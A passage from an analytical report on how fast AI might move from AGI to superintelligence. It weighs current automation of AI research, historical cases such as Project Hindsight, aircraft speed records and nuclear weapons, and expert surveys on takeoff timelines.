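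The paper argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, and compress years of progress into months or less. Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, an Israeli report, adds the authors' estimate that within the next few years AI could fully automate research projects that now take people months. According to InfoCom, they accept that a hardware shortage, the difficulty of automating everything, or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion.

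The paper's account of current automation relies on Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's research intern, so it doesn't independently confirm either. Its authors are well placed to see what AI does inside the companies, but their forecast still depends on what happens after the last human tasks disappear.

The paper recommends that governments require companies to report the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The spending figures would be especially useful because the calculation by Cunningham and his co-authors depends on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and they found no public data on this.

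### What the results mean for the four views

People who expect automated researchers to compress decades of research into less time can cite the rise from under 1% to 26% and METR's estimate for Anthropic, because their forecasts require changes of this kind at this stage. The measured gains are still far below the 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups in *AI 2027*, which apply to much more capable systems.

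Agents play a small part in planning and made only small contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, where the easy improvements had already been made. Both findings fit the view that superintelligence needs further scientific advances. The agents' rising score for choosing next steps counts against that view, because research judgement is one of the abilities that should improve slowly if the view is right.

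OpenAI's experience in August supports the view that hardware limits the pace of AI research. After the company restricted work on a new model called Astra for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

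These measurements are least useful for judging whether only a few ideas separate AGI from superintelligence. They concern language models, and Byrnes expects the decisive idea to produce a different kind of AI. He also expects language models to help find that idea as tools rather than as researchers, and most of what Anthropic and OpenAI report still fits that description. If models began to choose and complete whole projects without supervision, he would have to revise that part of his forecast.

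None of these results comes from a system at AGI level, and the speed-up from automation does not have to grow in proportion to the share of work automated. By Amdahl's law, cutting people's share of the work from a tenth to a hundredth raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Small gains today are therefore weak evidence that gains after AGI will be small.

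## What other technologies and expert surveys suggest

Nobody can yet observe the step from AGI to superintelligence, so people also look for evidence in the history of other technologies and in surveys of AI researchers. The history shows how much research other inventions needed and how fast they improved once they worked. The surveys show what thousands of researchers expect, though small changes in a question can change the answer by decades.

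### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began studying whether its research spending had produced better weapons. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and naval mines. Teams of specialists compared each one with an older system that did roughly the same job, identified the new technology, and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

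The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge with no particular use in mind. About 61% of the events had a specific weapon requirement as their goal, and defence money paid for about 95%, directly or indirectly.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's undirected research, commissioned its own study, TRACES, from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. Completed in 1968, TRACES covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by freezing them). The researchers traced about 340 events behind them, some more than 50 years old, and classed roughly 70% as undirected research, 20%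 as research with a practical aim and 10% as development. The undirected work peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The two studies disagree largely because they looked back over different periods. Project Hindsight counted nothing from before 1945, and most of the weapons it studied dated from around 1960. According to its report, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected research behind these weapons was therefore too old for the study to count.

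The TRACES figures show how strong this effect can be. Of every 100 events, 70 were undirected, and about 90% of those were finished at least ten years before the innovation, which leaves only 7 in the last ten years. If the other 30 events all fell in those ten years, a study with a ten-year window would have found 7 undirected events out of 37, or 19% instead of 70%. A twenty-year window on modern AI would have a similar effect, because it would include the transformer but leave out backpropagation.

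Besides covering different periods, the two studies looked at different kinds of projects, one military and the other civilian, which may draw on different kinds of research. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited the agency paying for it. Both counted events without weighting them by importance. Project Hindsight credited few of its 710 events to basic science, but one of those few was the transistor, which mattered more than most of the others.

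Estimating how much research AI has needed in total requires looking as far back as TRACES did. Project Hindsight's approach is more relevant to the step from AGI to superintelligence, because it measured what a new system needed beyond what its predecessor already contained.

For most systems, the teams found 100 to 150 contributions from after 1945 and never felt they had found them all. Systems that improved more on their predecessors needed more contributions. This counts against the view that a few ideas separate AGI from superintelligence. However, four bodies of work were each important to many systems: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors.

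Project Hindsight also found that engineers underestimated how much research remained. Work on at least three systems began after mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind Minuteman II happened after development had started. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, designers had extrapolated from experience, and the more advanced the proposed system, the more they had to extrapolate. The builders of the first AGI could easily make the same mistake about superintelligence.

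### Sudden jumps and changes of pace

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has examined how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. That rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

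*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of them, and at least a century in 15. Some of these jumps depend on patchy early data. Only ten events clearly produced more than a century's progress at once. They affected 12 of the 38 trends and accounted for about 14% of total progress in an average trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the study deliberately selected trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

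Neither of the two AI trends contained a ten-year jump in progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without one from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet's error rate wasn't ten years ahead of its trend, although there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

This measure would miss most of the takeoffs that forecasters describe. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would need a ten-billionfold gain. Davidson and Houlden think three years' worth of progress in a single year is more likely than not, but that would count as a jump of only two years. The rarity of century-long jumps in other fields is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff in AI.

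A lasting change of pace is a better comparison. AI Impacts describes four large ones.

| Measure | Pace before | Pace after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe, after the printing press | doubled every 104 years | doubled every 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Aircraft speed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
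| Land speed record, around the first jet cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

So progress on a single measure can become ten or even ninety times as fast within a few years, with only humans doing the research. But the research itself did not become ninety times as fast, since aircraft already had jet engines when somebody put one in a car.

### Aircraft after 1903

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and official speed records began three years later at about 26 mph. By November 1945, a Gloster Meteor jet had reached 606 mph, according to the list *Air speed record*. The record rose fairly evenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. That jump came in 1956, when Britain's Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, equal to 19 years of progress.

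| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1955 | 26 mph | 822 mph | 16 mph |
| 1955–1965 | 822 mph | 2,070 mph | 129 mph |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 mph | 2,193 mph | 11 mph |

Research effort grew enormously over the first of these periods. The US government's aeronautics research agency started in 1915 with a budget of $5,000 and had about 8,000 employees when it became part of NASA in 1958. As effort grew, the speed record rose by a roughly constant number of miles per hour each year for half a century. It rose much faster for a decade after supersonic flight arrived, then almost stopped rising. Very fast aircraft get extremely hot and burn a lot of fuel, and few customers needed them; today's airliners cruise more slowly than the Meteor flew in 1945.

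Progress in aircraft looks much less gradual when measured by the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For centuries, the fastest crossings were by ship. In 1919 an aircraft made the first nonstop flight across, at an average of 106 knots, which AI Impacts counts as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record jumped because aircraft, whose range had been growing gradually, could finally fly the whole way and so overtook ships.

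AI could behave the same way. A system that improves steadily on every test might still change the pace of research abruptly once it can finish a whole project without help.

### Nuclear explosives from 1945 to 1952

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally didn't think they were possible a few years before the first ones. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. According to *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023), the Manhattan Project took three years to develop a bomb, and the two that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 had yields of about 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT.

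According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, Fat Man, the second atomic bomb used in war, put explosive energy per kilogram about 7,000 years ahead of its previous trend. Energy per dollar didn't improve at first. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more Fat Man cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is included.

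The Manhattan Project cost $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 prices, and about 90% of that went to factories and to producing uranium and plutonium rather than to research. Once the basic physics was known, industrial capacity largely determined when the bomb would be ready. According to the hardware view, AI progress will depend on chip factories and power stations in much the same way.

The hydrogen bomb followed a different course, in which one new idea solved a problem that nine years of work had not. Edward Teller and others were working on ways to ignite hydrogen with a fission bomb by 1942, but their early design would not have worked. In early 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a way to use a fission bomb's energy to compress the fuel first. The United States tested the idea less than two years later, in November 1952, with a yield of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times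 that of Fat Man.

That first device weighed about 74 tonnes with its cooling equipment, too heavy to use as a weapon. Per tonne, it released about 30 times as much energy as Fat Man. The largest bomb ever tested, in 1961, yielded the equivalent of 50 million tons of TNT, only five times as much as the 1952 device. The armed forces later moved to smaller warheads.

Both sides of the takeoff debate can cite this case. It shows that a missing idea can delay a well-funded project for years, as people who expect superintelligence to need further scientific advances would predict. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would point out that it also shows how much a single idea can advance a field once somebody has it.

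The reason for the leap in explosive power matters more than its size. AI Impacts attributes it to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds, not to the chain reaction itself. No improvement to TNT could have released even a small part of that extra energy. Aircraft designers had no comparable untapped source of speed, so aircraft got faster gradually. A new kind of AI that learned far more efficiently than today's models might bring a leap like the one in explosives. If superintelligence instead comes from thousands of improvements to existing models, aircraft are the better comparison.

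### Inventions that several people made

Automated researchers would add a great many minds to the search, so it matters for AI how much these histories depended on particular people. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. Kelly (2010) reports that their cases run from 1420 to 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway.

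In the 1963 paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton added that, besides the necessary knowledge and tools, there must be enough people paying attention to the problem. Backpropagation fits this description, since several people invented it years before many AI researchers were looking for such a method.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes the older disagreement behind this work, over whether ideas come mainly from individual creativity or are "in the air". A list of duplicates can't settle it, because it leaves out inventions that nobody made. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated the problem with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, two or more people reach for 264 of the apples, one person reaches for 368, and nobody reaches for the other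 368. Duplicates make up 42% of the apples found, which looks like strong evidence that discoveries are inevitable, even though more than a third of the apples were never found.

The same example shows what extra researchers would add. Doubling the number of people to 2,000 raises the number of apples found from 632 to 865. That is only 37% more, because many people reach for an apple somebody else has already found. Losing any one person makes hardly any difference in either case.

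Copies of an AI system would do worse if they all pursued the same idea. A significant number of the important scientific contributions that Project Hindsight traced came from people who were not recognised experts at the time. In the cases it sampled, the successful researcher had pursued an approach that colleagues disagreed about, broken away from them and found new funding. A million copies with the same opinions might all reject such an approach, so a company would have to deliberately make its AI researchers disagree with each other.

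### Tools that could not do research

None of these technologies did its own research, and most, like aircraft and bombs, didn't even help people design better versions. The closest exceptions are books, which spread the knowledge that people used to improve printing, and computers, which engineers use to design better chips. In both cases, people still had to do most of the thinking.

History is therefore better evidence about how much research a step needs than about how long it would take after AGI. Progress in AI might also depend on many contributions, like the 100 or more behind a new missile, and include years of failure like those before the hydrogen bomb. But human researchers did the work in all these cases, so their timelines, fast or slow, neither support nor refute the view that automated researchers would shorten the decades.

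### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) questioned 170 experts in 2012 and 2013, long before the paper appeared in an online archive. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligence as one that greatly surpassed every human in most professions.

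In 2016, and again in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts put similar questions to people who had published at leading AI conferences. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point, then estimate the chance that, within two years and within thirty years of its arrival, there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

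| Survey | Total respondents | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |

AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of its questions, so fewer people answered these than the totals suggest.

A straight line between the two answers from 2022 reaches 50% after about 24 years, which suggests that the typical respondent expected a takeoff more than ten times as long as the two years Lifland expects. This estimate is rough, because medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's view.

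The respondents' forecasts look too slow given the question's wording, because "or vastly cheaper" lets a machine qualify without being any cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that costs are falling at a rate that would make a fixed AI workload about a thousand times cheaper to run in five years. Machines that started out only slightly cheaper than people would then qualify within a few years. Either the respondents expected costs to stop falling, or many of them overlooked the words "or vastly cheaper".

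AI Impacts also asked how high-level machine intelligence would affect technology in general. In both surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological improvement would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Respondents thought such a speed-up was more likely than machines vastly better than people, which makes sense if they expect it to come from large numbers of AI systems at roughly human level. Cotra proposes a similar measure on Planned Obsolescence, counting how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year.

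### How wording and sampling change the answer

AI Impacts asked about fast progress in a third way, by presenting the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, finds that since 2016 a majority of respondents have given this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

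That seems hard to reconcile with the 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years. The difference comes partly from the longer period and partly from the word "could", since people can accept the argument without expecting the result. Read separately, the two questions give very different impressions of what AI researchers believe.

The best-documented framing effect concerns dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses nearly the same questions as in earlier years, so the answers can be compared over time. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

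| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for these two similar-sounding milestones were still 56 years apart in the latest survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. The gap is more than twice as long as the takeoff implied by the 2022 answers, so takeoff forecasts that depend on the exact wording of a survey question deserve little trust.

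Survey results also depend on who answers. For its latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The organisers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Adding more company staff would therefore probably shift the survey towards a faster takeoff. Company staff know more about the newest systems, but many also own shares in the companies that build them.

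*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. Such optimism would affect all these surveys, wherever their respondents work.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, at first misread a result from its own survey. It had asked a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported a 23% chance of this scenario, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that it matched the world best. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

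The share of a panel that would choose a scenario is easy to confuse with the probability that the scenario will happen, but the two can differ a lot. A forecaster who expected AI to be impressive but patchy might be sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and also sure that it would not happen.

Dates for AGI vary just as widely between groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives by 2100, while forecasters with a strong record expected it in 2047. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stricter version that must also assemble a model car. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează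 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed.

In the same poll, about 52% of respondents said AGI would require a fundamental discovery, 26% said present methods might be enough, and 19% said they were enough. Six percent thought superintelligence had already arrived, and 13% expected it to take more than 25 years. The sample is small, but it suggests that in October 2026, after the year's mathematical proofs, many still thought AI needed further scientific advances.

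### The forecasters' record on AI

Experts in recent surveys have mostly underestimated AI. Between 2016 and 2024, their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer. New evidence should push well-calibrated forecasts later about as often as earlier, so three revisions in a row in the same direction suggest that the first dates were too late.

Shorter forecasts show the same error more clearly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score predicted for 2030. The problems change over time, so later systems might score lower on newer sets.

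Experts disagreed more about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it came 14 years before 2040.

People who build detailed models of takeoff have also made mistakes in the other direction. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project moved its forecast date for a superhuman coder about four years later, then moved its forecasts earlier again during 2026.

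None of this experience has tested forecasts of what follows AGI. Forecasters can learn from their predictions about a programming test, which prove right or wrong within a year or two, but they have had no such feedback on takeoff. That may be why surveyed experts' median estimate for the chance of vastly better machines within two years of AGI was 10% in 2012–2013, 2016 and 2022, even though AI changed greatly over that period.
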